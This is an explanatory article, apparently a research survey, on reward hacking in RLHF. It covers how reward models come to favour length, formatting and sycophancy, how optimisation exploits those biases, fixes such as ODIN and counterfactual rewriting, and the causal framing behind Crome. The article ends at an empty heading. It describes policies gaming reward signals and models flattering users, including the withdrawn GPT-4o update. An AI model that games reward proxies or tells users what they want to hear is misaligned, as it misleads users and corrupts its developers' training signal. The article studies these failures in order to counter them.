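# Training reward models to resist reward hacking when the spurious attributes are not known in advance

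## How does a reward model come to reward the wrong things?

A reward model scores answers to queries. Chatbot developers use one because human judges are too slow and too expensive to grade every answer a language model produces during training. Instead, people compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores to train the language model, called the policy. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was used to train both ChatGPT and Claude.

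The reward model's scores limit how good the policy can become. Causal attributes, such as whether an answer's facts are right and whether it addresses what the user asked, make the answer better or worse for its query. Spurious attributes are only correlated with the preferred answers in the training data. Length is the usual example, because careful answers are often long but padding does not improve a bad answer. A reward model that rewards length also rewards padding, and a policy that exploits this to score higher without answering any better is reward hacking.

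Length is now a widely suspected spurious attribute, but an attribute that nobody has thought of is harder to deal with. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this harder case with Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), which trains a reward model to respond to the attributes that a second language model identifies as causes of quality and to ignore the rest. The problem Crome is meant to fix starts in ordinary training, even when every step works as intended.

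### Learning from comparisons

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe. A labeller sees a query with two answers and marks the better one, which yields a preference pair. The developer copies a language model, swaps the final layer that predicts the next word for a layer that outputs one number, and trains the copy on the pairs. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the numbers to the choices. If the two answers have scores r1 and r2, then

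P(A1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

where σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters. A score of 7 means nothing until one knows what other answers to the same query received.

Training then minimises the loss −ln σ(r_better − r_worse), averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the better answer scores 1 point higher and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on its weights. The label records only which answer won, and no term in the loss depends on why it won.

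As described above, a scalar reward model scores each answer on its own. A pairwise model takes the query and both answers together and outputs the gap between the answers. It can compare the two answers, but it gives no score for a single answer, and the order in which they appear may affect the result. Srivastava and colleagues trained both kinds from the same base model (Gemma-2-9B-IT). Without any countermeasure against spurious attributes, the pairwise model ranked 81.2% of the pairs in a standard test set correctly and the scalar model 79.1%. Both kinds learn from the same labels and can learn to reward the same spurious attributes.

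### How length acquires weight

An invented dataset of ten preference pairs is enough to show the mechanism. In every pair the labeller chose a correct answer over an incorrect one, and length played no part in the choice. In eight of the ten, the correct answer also happened to be the longer. Suppose the reward model can recognise the correct answer in five of the pairs (simple sums, say) and cannot in the other five (obscure points of tax law), and that each group of five contains four pairs with a longer correct answer and one with a shorter. Let the score of an answer be

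r = a · (recognisably correct) + b · (longer of the two)

where each bracket is 1 or 0 and both weights start at zero.

At the start the model gives every pair a probability of 0.5, and each pair pushes the weights by 0.5 towards whatever features its preferred answer has. The weight a receives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the weight b receives (8 − 2) × 0.5 = 3. Length therefore gets the larger first update, although no labeller cared about it. As training continues, a grows until the model is almost certain of the right answers to the five sums, which then add almost nothing to the loss. The five tax questions then determine b. Their loss is 4 ln(1 + e^−b) + ln(1 + e^b), which is lowest where σ(b) = 4/5, or b = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The finished model prefers the correct answer wherever it can recognise correctness, and everywhere else it gives the longer answer a probability of 0.8.

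Favoring the longer answer works well on these ten pairs, but it fails when the longer answer to a tax question is wrong. More data of the same kind will not help, because ten thousand pairs in the same proportions give b = ln 4 again.

Real preference data favour longer answers less strongly than the ten invented examples do, but the reward models trained on them still favour length heavily. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three datasets in which the longer answer was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. The scores from the reward models trained on these datasets correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively, measured across eight answers to the same query. The correlation was highest for the dataset that favoured longer answers least. Singhal and colleagues then tracked individual pairs through training and found that the gap between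 the two scores stayed near zero for most of them. The model became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, and its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. They suggest that a reward model may learn mostly from a small set of easy, length-biased pairs, much as the model in the example above learns from the tax questions.

### From misjudging answers to seeking out the misjudged ones

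The failure described so far is that the reward model misjudges answers. A second failure begins when a policy is optimised against the reward model. The two need separate treatment because the second can be large even when the first is small.

Best-of-N selection is the simplest form of optimisation, and it doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes N answers to a query, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a quirk that the reward model scores above everything else. With the same reward model, the quirk reaches the user in 1% of cases when N = 1, about 4% when N = 4, 28% when N = 32, and 63% when N = 100. This is why rare spurious attributes tend to show up only at large N.

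The standard measure of how far optimisation has moved a policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. For best-of-N it comes to

ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is 0.64 for N = 4 and 2.50 for N = 32. The derivation is short. Give every answer its percentile v in the reward model's ranking of what the original policy writes. Ordinary answers spread evenly over v from 0 to 1. The best of N has the density N·v^(N−1), and the average of ln(N·v^(N−1)) under that density is the formula. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the expression is strictly speaking an upper bound. The true distance can be smaller, since a language model may well write the same answer twice.

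Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence to keep the policy from straying too far. When Singhal and colleagues used PPO with their length-biased reward models on the WebGPT data, which consist of long-form questions with human labels, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length, while 27% and 53% remained on the other two datasets. They also trained policies without a reward model, rewarding only closeness to a generous target length. On WebGPT, these policies won 56% of comparisons against the starting policy, compared with 58% for policies trained with the learned reward model. On the other two datasets, they did one percentage point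 better than policies trained with the reward model. Language models judged the comparisons and may favour longer answers, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the length-trained policy also did better than picking the longest of eight answers, which gave longer text.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the separate reward model with a score computed from the policy's probabilities, β · ln(π(answer)/π0(answer)), where π is the policy in training, π0 the original policy and β a constant. The full score has another term that depends only on the query, but it cancels in the difference between two answers' scores, so the Bradley–Terry loss can be applied directly to the policy. The preference pairs can come from human labellers. In the on-policy variant, the policy writes several answers and a reward model labels the best and the worst, so the reward model's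 errors enter through the labels.

Under all of these methods quality can first rise and then stall or fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fits the pattern with a formula. Its experiments compare the reward model under optimisation with a "gold" reward model, whose score stands in for true quality. For reinforcement learning the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − γ ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and γ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/γ − 1) and declines from there. The KL penalty, which looks like the obvious brake, brought no measurable improvement in the gold score attainable at a given distance. Dropping the separate reward model is no escape either: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and its relatives, with GPT-4's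 verdicts in place of the gold score.

Adding comparisons to the training data improves performance, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence allowed or of ln M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Each doubling of the data therefore adds the same small amount to the KL divergence that can be used before performance levels off.

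### The attributes on record

After length, formatting is the best-documented spurious attribute. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested several preference models on pairs of answers that differed only in whether a given format had been removed, with 200 pairs for each format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version half the time. A scalar reward model built on Llama 3 chose bold text in 95.5% of cases and lists in 68.5%, but emojis in only 15%, so a model can be biased against a format as well as towards it. Very little data is needed to create such a bias. When Zhang and colleagues made 0.7% of the training pairs favour lists solely for being lists, the preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Policies then trained with PPO, or with repeated rounds of DPO,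 used the favoured formats more than policies trained with a single round of DPO.

Sycophancy, or agreement with the user at the expense of truth, is harder to count because it is a property of content. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that both people and preference models sometimes choose a well-written answer that endorses the user's mistake over one that corrects it. Best-of-N selection with the preference model behind Claude 2 gave more sycophantic answers than selection with a model adjusted to avoid them. A later analysis of three preference datasets, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), qualifies this finding. Preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average, but ties are common, and the largest margins often occur where the user deserved agreement. Length is similarly ambiguous, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points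 out that part of its correlation with reward reflects answers that contain more substance. The same attribute can therefore improve answers to some queries and be spurious for others.

Singhal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested reward models from 2024 or earlier, and some developers have since cleaned their data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, including the one that then led a major leaderboard. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems and compared an incorrect answer with short and padded versions of a correct one. An older model still favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, had the opposite bias and penalised padding so much that they scored short wrong answers above long correct ones.

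Sycophancy was more persistent. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model ranked the right option first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. The older model had the 63% rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. All five also gave correct answers lower scores when they opened with an expression of doubt, which reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.

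The familiar bias toward length also returns when training does nothing to counter it. Srivastava and colleagues selected 1,105 test pairs in which the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. Their conventionally trained pairwise model was 81.2% accurate on the whole test set but only 65.3% accurate on these pairs. A preference for longer answers would produce such a 16-point drop, though these pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

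### RewardBench and reWordBench

That test set was RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues built. Each query comes with two answers, one verified as better than the other, and the queries fall into four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A model's accuracy is the share of queries for which it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would give about 50%.

reWordBench, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), applies 28 transformations to the RewardBench examples, among them paraphrases, typing errors and stray quotation marks, which should leave the ranking of the two answers unchanged. It measures how far accuracy falls as a result.

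One of the transformations exposed a spurious attribute in RewardBench. In all its mathematics examples, the better answer puts the final result in a box and the worse one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%. A reward model can therefore score highly on RewardBench partly by relying on shortcuts it should ignore. Both benchmarks also use a fixed set of answers. They can detect a reward model that misjudges those answers, but finding the misjudged answers that a policy would learn to produce requires optimising a policy against the reward model.

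## Why is it not enough to list the spurious attributes and remove them?

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long answers can remove the effect of length from the score. Several methods do this well, but they all need the developer to specify the attribute, whether as a number to measure, a label to sort answers by or an instruction for rewriting them.

### Removing an attribute that has a name

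Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs instead of one: a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. During training the sum r_Q + r_L has to predict the human choices through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A second loss pulls the two scores apart:

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer and ρ is the correlation across a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L correlates perfectly with length and r_Q is uncorrelated with it. A third loss keeps the weights behind the two outputs at right angles, so that they draw on different features. After training, the developer discards r_L and optimises the policy against r_Q alone.

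On held-out human comparisons, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, although the preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of the pairs. GPT-4 also rated policies trained on r_Q higher than policies of similar answer length trained on an ordinary reward model, and a small panel of students agreed. Some length bias seems to remain, however. Where people preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still below chance. These pairs may be hard, or the reason may be that the loss measures correlation over answers to many different queries, while a ranking compares two answers to the same query.

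ODIN requires the spurious attribute to be specified in advance because its loss explicitly includes response length, L. Chen and colleagues assume a training signal for all but one of the reward model's outputs, since otherwise nothing would determine which output should represent which attribute. They leave other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

Statisticians have long removed variables with a much older method called partialling out. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a world in which a hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of an answer's content and its length. Human preference depends on content alone. The reward model receives the length and a noisy measurement of the content, and ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53. Partialling out first predicts both the preference and the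 measured content from length, subtracts those predictions, and fits the reward to what is left. The weight on length then falls to about zero, so padding an answer no longer raises its reward.

In this simulation, ordinary regression gives length a nonzero weight only because the measurement of content is noisy. Length then serves as a second clue to content, as it did in the earlier example of the tax questions. In a linear model, partialling out length gives content the same weight as ordinary regression does (the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem). Length therefore gets a weight of zero because the analyst chose to leave it out of the final score. The data did not show that length was spurious, which Fokoué knew from having built the simulation.

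The same idea extends to attributes other than length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance: an answer should get the same score that it would have got if the chosen attribute, Z, had been different. Checking this directly takes a second version of each answer, which they consider very hard to produce. They therefore impose a weaker condition, that scores should have the same distribution whatever the value of Z. They sort the answers into bins by Z and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

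λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

where P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, the sum runs over all pairs of bins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, takes a large family of functions, finds the one whose average differs most between the two bins, and squares that difference. With the usual families it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it also catches differences in spread and shape that a correlation would miss.

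To test the penalty on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of their training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained policies with PPO and sampled 50 answers to each test query. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the sentence for 92.67% of queries. The penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and a variant that applies the penalty separately among preferred and among rejected answers reduced it to 19.78%.

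The gap between the two variants may arise because the plain penalty would penalize even a perfect reward model, whereas the separate version would not. The sentence usually accompanied the preferred answer, so a perfect model would give higher scores, on average, to answers that contain it. However, the separate version did worse in a test on film reviews that did not mention acting. It classified 54.8% correctly, compared with 75.5% for the ordinary reward model and 89.5% for the plain penalty. Equal distributions are a statistical proxy for invariance, and the developer has to choose which form of the proxy to use as well as which attribute to target.

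### What a list does well

A more direct method is to write the missing second version. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, they took training pairs in which neither answer showed it and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They then briefly fine-tuned existing reward models to score the original preferred answer above the altered rejected one. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs were enough for each attribute.

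Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the models before and after the change on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one attribute, with three human judges for each pair. On average, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

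Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.7 and 17.0 points. For length, it fell by 3.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 100 test queries. It rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, also within chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these rises to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models had chosen the sycophantic answer less often than people did, and the structured answer about as often. So besides listing an attribute, the developer needs to know which way the model errs on it and by how much.

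Even so, there are good reasons to use a list. ODIN needs only one additional output, and the rewriting method needs a few hundred rewrites. Anyone can check the result by measuring the named attribute before and after. The effect on the targeted attribute can be very large, as in the fall from 92.67% to 19.78%. Several attributes can also be corrected at once. When Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled 1,500 rewrites for length, jargon and vagueness, the models' preference for all three moved towards the human rate, while their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

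Developers can list every spurious attribute before training for some purposes, but not for judging answer quality in general. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) is a case where they can. It varies the demographic information in a query and requires the policy's conclusions, recommendations and tone to stay the same. The spurious attributes there are protected characteristics, which are known in advance.

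### Traits that nobody thought to list

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait that hardly anyone would have thought to list. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. Staff noticed but did not find the level alarming. Mentions of these creatures became even more frequent with GPT-5.4, and an analysis of user traffic found them concentrated in a user-selectable "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

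The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, the signal favoured the ones with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of creatures grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop, in which rewarded answers containing creature words became training examples for later models. OpenAI does not explain how it built the signal, so it may not have been a reward model trained on human comparisons. The failure still has the same form, because the signal rewarded something that merely accompanied the intended quality.

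After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the developers had to add a written instruction to suppress its mentions of goblins. Their search of its training data had also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Filtering only the first word noticed would have missed the other creatures, while filtering all animal words would have removed the legitimate uses of "frog" too.

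Developers can also miss a spurious attribute they already know about. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

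OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before deployment tracked it. The model did well on the standard tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model anyway. Developers can extend their lists of spurious attributes after each such incident, or run automated searches for biases they have not thought of, but they can't remove an attribute until a person or a search has found it.

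### Where the weight goes

Removing only the attributes on an incomplete list can also make the reward model rely more on the spurious attributes that the list misses. In the earlier example of ten preference pairs, the reward model ended with a weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 on length. Suppose the longer answer in every pair is also the only one with bullets. Length and bullets then carry the same information, and training that starts both weights at zero keeps them equal, at about 0.69 each. If the developer fixes the weight on length at zero, training puts the whole 1.39 on bullets. The model fits the data as well as before, but a policy that adds bullets to a short wrong answer now gains twice as much reward from them.

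The loss in ODIN would prevent the reward model from replacing a preference for length with a preference for lists, because a score based on lists still correlates with length in the training data. For the same reason, it also penalises substantive content that tends to make answers longer. The developer either lets the model rely on a correlated attribute instead or risks removing some of the quality signal along with the bias. Such overcorrection may explain why, as Fein and colleagues found, some newer reward models score short wrong answers above long correct ones.

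*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) recounts that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can amplify its reliance on another, which researchers who study classifiers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. Making a model indifferent to a family of edits guarantees that it depends on just the core features, but only if those edits cover every shortcut.

General-purpose penalties on the size of a model's weights are no substitute for listing and removing the spurious attributes. On the synthetic data in *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025), an L1 penalty, which favours using few features, put all the weight on the shortcut. An L2 penalty, which favours many small weights, spread the weight over the shortcut and the features correlated with it.

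The direct evidence for reward models and related models is thinner. *Beacon* (2025) reports a whack-a-mole pattern in language models that had to choose between a sycophantic answer and a better one, but it changed only the models' prompts. When the prompt warned Llama 3.1 8B against being swayed by emotional framing, a new kind of error appeared and accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.67%. But errors from emotional framing also rose, from about 7.5% to 14.7% of all cases, so the warning failed and the new errors did not replace the old ones. In the pooled training by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three biases shrank together, which is evidence against the pattern. But they measured only the five attributes on their list. Their only other check was RewardBench, which they call a coarse measure and which showed a small change, so a shift to a sixth attribute could have gone unnoticed.

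### Traits too rare to penalise

Statistical penalties also work poorly on rare attributes, even named ones. If an attribute occurs in one answer in a thousand, a batch of 128 pairs, the size Chen and colleagues used, contains no example of it 77% of the time, and a penalty computed on such a batch cannot act on the attribute. Wang and colleagues had a version of this problem when they tested for discrimination, and had to merge similar demographic terms into 60 groups so that each batch held enough examples of each group.

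Optimisation can still spread a rare trait to many users if the reward model overrates it, like the quirk in the earlier best-of-N example. Reinforcement learning also changes the statistics that the penalty relied on. Chen and colleagues point out that the relation between reward and length can keep shifting during training because the policy's answers change. A reward model whose scores don't correlate with length on the training data may therefore develop a correlation on the answers that the policy learns to write.

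Rewriting works better for rare attributes because a language model can produce a thousand examples of an attribute that occurs naturally only once, but someone still has to specify the attribute.

### Starting from the causes

Srivastava and colleagues criticise earlier methods for targeting only spurious attributes specified in advance, and they turn the problem round. They divide the attributes of an answer A to a query Q into causal attributes C(A) and spurious attributes SP(A), and assume that the true reward R* depends only on the query and the causal ones:

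R* = f(Q, C(A))

Given the query and the causal attributes C(A), the spurious attributes SP(A) are assumed to provide no further information about the true reward. SP(A) may be enormous, but nobody needs to know what it contains. C(A) is assumed to be far smaller, and its relation to the reward is assumed to stay the same if other people label the answers or another model writes them, whereas correlations involving SP(A) may change. Under these assumptions, a developer could work from a short list of causes for each query instead of trying to list every spurious attribute. Srivastava and colleagues ask how to train a reward model to resist reward hacking when the developer has access only to the causal attributes and does not know which spurious ones the model might exploit.

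## What makes an attribute a cause of quality, and can data alone reveal it?

A short list of causes helps only if we can tell which attributes belong on it. The usual test is to intervene on an answer by changing one attribute, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the answer gets better or worse. For example, correcting a wrong date improves a history answer, but repeating its first paragraph makes it longer without improving it.

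Srivastava and colleagues express this idea as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others. An arrow runs from the query Q to the causal attributes C(A), because the query determines which attributes matter. Q and C(A) both have arrows to the true reward R*, but the spurious attributes SP(A) do not. Double-headed links show that SP(A) is correlated with Q and with C(A), without specifying why.

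The missing arrow does not mean that spurious attributes and reward are uncorrelated. Suppose that half of all answers to a query are accurate, that accuracy alone determines the reward, and that 80% of the accurate answers are long but only 30% of the inaccurate ones. Then 73% of the long answers are accurate, against 22% of the short ones, so long answers earn more on average. Among the accurate answers, though, long and short ones earn the same. In symbols, the assumption is

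R* ⊥ SP(A) | Q, C(A)

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Srivastava and colleagues want the learned reward model's score to satisfy the same condition.

### Stable and unstable correlations

Under the stability assumption, the graph also applies to other labellers and answer generators, and only the link from Q and C(A) to R* has to stay the same. In RewardBench's mathematics examples, the correlation between boxed results and answer quality is unstable, since another source of answers could have boxed the result in the worse answer.

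The idea comes from earlier work on classifiers. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network trained on photographs of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, which learns to classify the landscape and fails on a cow on a beach. The paper calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Its method for finding such correlations is to compare environments, which are datasets gathered under different conditions. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, so the classifier should not rely on it.

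Their numerical example shows how the comparison works. A variable X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2:

X1 = noise, Y = X1 + noise, X2 = Y + noise

The first two noise terms have variance σ² and the last has variance 1. Predicting Y from X1 alone gives X1 a weight of 1 in every environment. Predicting Y from both variables gives weights of 1/(σ² + 1) on X1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X2. The weights are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. The two-variable rule is more accurate within either environment, but it predicts Y badly if someone sets X2 to a million, while the rule based on X1 is unaffected.

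Invariant risk minimisation turns the comparison into a training loss. If L_e(Φ) is the loss of a model Φ in environment e, training minimises

Σ_e [ L_e(Φ) + λ · (dL_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the model is not optimal there, and the penalty grows.

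Arjovsky and colleagues compare whole datasets. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, compare two versions of a single text and give the formal definition of the counterfactual invariance that Wang and colleagues aim for. If X(z) is the text with an irrelevant property Z set to the value z, a predictor f has to satisfy

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

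Veitch and colleagues also explain that the causal structure determines whether a developer should use the plain penalty from the sycophancy test or the version that treats preferred and rejected answers separately. If the text causes the label, and Z and the label are related only through a common cause, the scores must be independent of Z, so the plain penalty is appropriate. If the label causes the text, the scores must be independent of Z among texts with the same label, which requires the separate version. In a test of the second case, a model had to predict from a review whether the product was clothing, and applying the plain penalty to sentiment made it more sensitive to swapped adjectives. Satisfying the right penalty is necessary for counterfactual invariance but does not guarantee it.

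An attribute's link to quality can be stable across datasets without being counterfactually invariant. If careful writers everywhere write longer answers, length predicts quality in every dataset, even though padding does not improve an answer. The correlation breaks only once training selects answers for their length, as happens when a policy learns from the reward model. Crome therefore needs attributes whose link to reward has not only been stable so far but also survives optimisation.

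### Two reward functions that fit the same data

Suppose the more accurate answer in every preference pair is also the longer one. One reward function gives 2 points for accuracy and none for length, and another gives 2 points for length and none for accuracy. Both score the more accurate answer 2 points higher in every pair, so they give it the same 0.88 probability of being preferred and have the same loss. The same is true of any function whose points for accuracy and length add up to 2. But if a short accurate answer is paired with a long inaccurate one, the first function gives the accurate answer a 0.88 probability of being preferred, and the second gives that probability to the inaccurate answer. Statisticians call such a reward function non-identifiable, because no amount of data like the original pairs can distinguish it from the others.

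Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the query and its two answers like a treatment in a medical trial and the label as its outcome. An analyst can then learn from preference data how labels respond to changes in the text if, among other things, the analyst has captured every feature that influences the reward and no hidden trait of the labellers affects both what they see and how they judge it. Every combination of the relevant features must also have some chance of occurring, a condition they call latent positivity, which fails when two features always occur together.

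Attributes rarely coincide perfectly in practice, but a strong correlation between them is enough to harm a reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers from UltraFeedback, the dataset Srivastava and colleagues used to train their reward models, and existing scores for the answers' truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and trained ordinary reward models on samples in which the two scores correlated to different degrees. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training sample and on pairs in which the scores were negatively correlated.

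| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63. More data would in principle close the gap, since every combination still occurs. But both attributes in this experiment were causes of the reward, so even with a correct list of causes, the model would still have to learn how much each one affects the reward.

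Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a more general negative result, which holds even when the attributes often disagree. Their example has two yes-or-no features, X1 and X2, a label Y, and data pooled from two environments of equal size. In one possible world X1 causes Y, and the two agree 75% of the time. Y then influences X2, which agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In a second possible world X2 causes Y, with 85% agreement, and it is X1 whose agreement with Y varies, between 80% and 70%. Once pooled, the two worlds produce identical data:

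- both features agree with Y in 63.75% of cases
- only X1 agrees with it in 11.25%
- only X2 agrees with it in 21.25%
- neither agrees with it in 3.75%

A learner that sees only the pooled data cannot tell which feature is the stable one. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever the spurious features carry information about the label, the same data also fit an explanation in which a spurious feature is the stable one.

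They also built both worlds from coloured images of handwritten digits. In the first, the digit's shape determined the label, and in the second, its colour did. A method that guesses the environments from an ordinary model's mistakes reached 67.2% on shifted test images in the first world but only 17.8% in the second, because it relied on shape in both. Invariant risk minimisation, which received the true environments, reached 66.4% and 84.7%.

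In preference data, unlike in this example, the answer exists before anyone labels it, so the label cannot influence its length. But a common cause can have the same effect. In the earlier example, a writer who knows tax law may both get the obscure points right and write more, so length predicts the label wherever the reward model cannot check those points. This is why the positive result of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar does not solve the problem for ordinary preference data, because it assumes that the analyst has captured all the features that matter.

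### What can break the tie

Data from several environments can reveal which attributes cause quality, provided the developer keeps the environments separate. The standard practice of pooling and shuffling the data destroys the information about which correlations vary between them. The environments also have to differ in the right ways, and two random halves of one dataset differ only by chance. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments carries over to new ones if there are about d − r + d/r suitably varied training environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number the model keeps. With d = 100 and r = 10, that is 100 environments. Two were often enough in their experiments, but they have no such guarantee for nonlinear models. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a nonlinear predictor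 that incurs almost none of the penalty their method uses to enforce invariance, and that matches the best invariant predictor on nearly all the training data. On test data far enough from the training environments, it behaves almost everywhere like a model trained in the ordinary way.

For reward models, the natural environments would be different groups of labellers or different answer generators. Groups of labellers pose their own problem because they may both want different things and ask different questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like answers full of jargon. They tested a similar case with one set of labels for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. When each objective appeared in training only with its own type of query, all three reward models scored below 55% on the mismatched combinations.

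A weaker kind of side information can replace known environments. Lin and colleagues let their method divide the data by an additional variable, such as the time or place of collection. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the method works if and only if this variable meets two conditions. First, once the causal attributes are known, the variable must add no information about the label. Second, for every spurious attribute, some division of the data by the variable must change how that attribute relates to the label.

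One test used photographs of faces in which smiling was correlated with gender. The method did not receive the gender labels, but it used seven other annotations, such as youth and eyeglasses. Its accuracy under the worst test conditions was 67.3%, compared with 47.6% for ordinary training and 75.0% for invariant risk minimisation with the gender labels. This suggests that a model can become less dependent on an attribute that nobody has named. But a single annotation brought no improvement, and the developer has to judge whether the chosen annotations meet the first condition. A division of the data computed from the inputs and labels alone violates that condition.

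Developers can intervene to create combinations of attributes that are missing from the data. For example, a developer who suspects that length is a spurious attribute can write short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones, then ask people to compare them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend moving preference collection in this direction. However, such a test separates only the attributes that someone thought to vary, and a rewrite meant to change length may also change tone.

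The remaining option is to rely on outside knowledge, with somebody stating that accuracy causes quality and length does not. Crome mostly does this, using an oracle language model as the source. The oracle also rewrites the answers in each preference pair, improving the rejected one and worsening the preferred one in a single causal attribute at a time. These rewrites resemble interventions, but no person compares them with the originals. A language model verifies each edit, and the direction of the edit then decides which version counts as better. The information the rewrites add to the original data is therefore the oracle's judgement about what makes an answer better.

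### Attributes that matter for some queries

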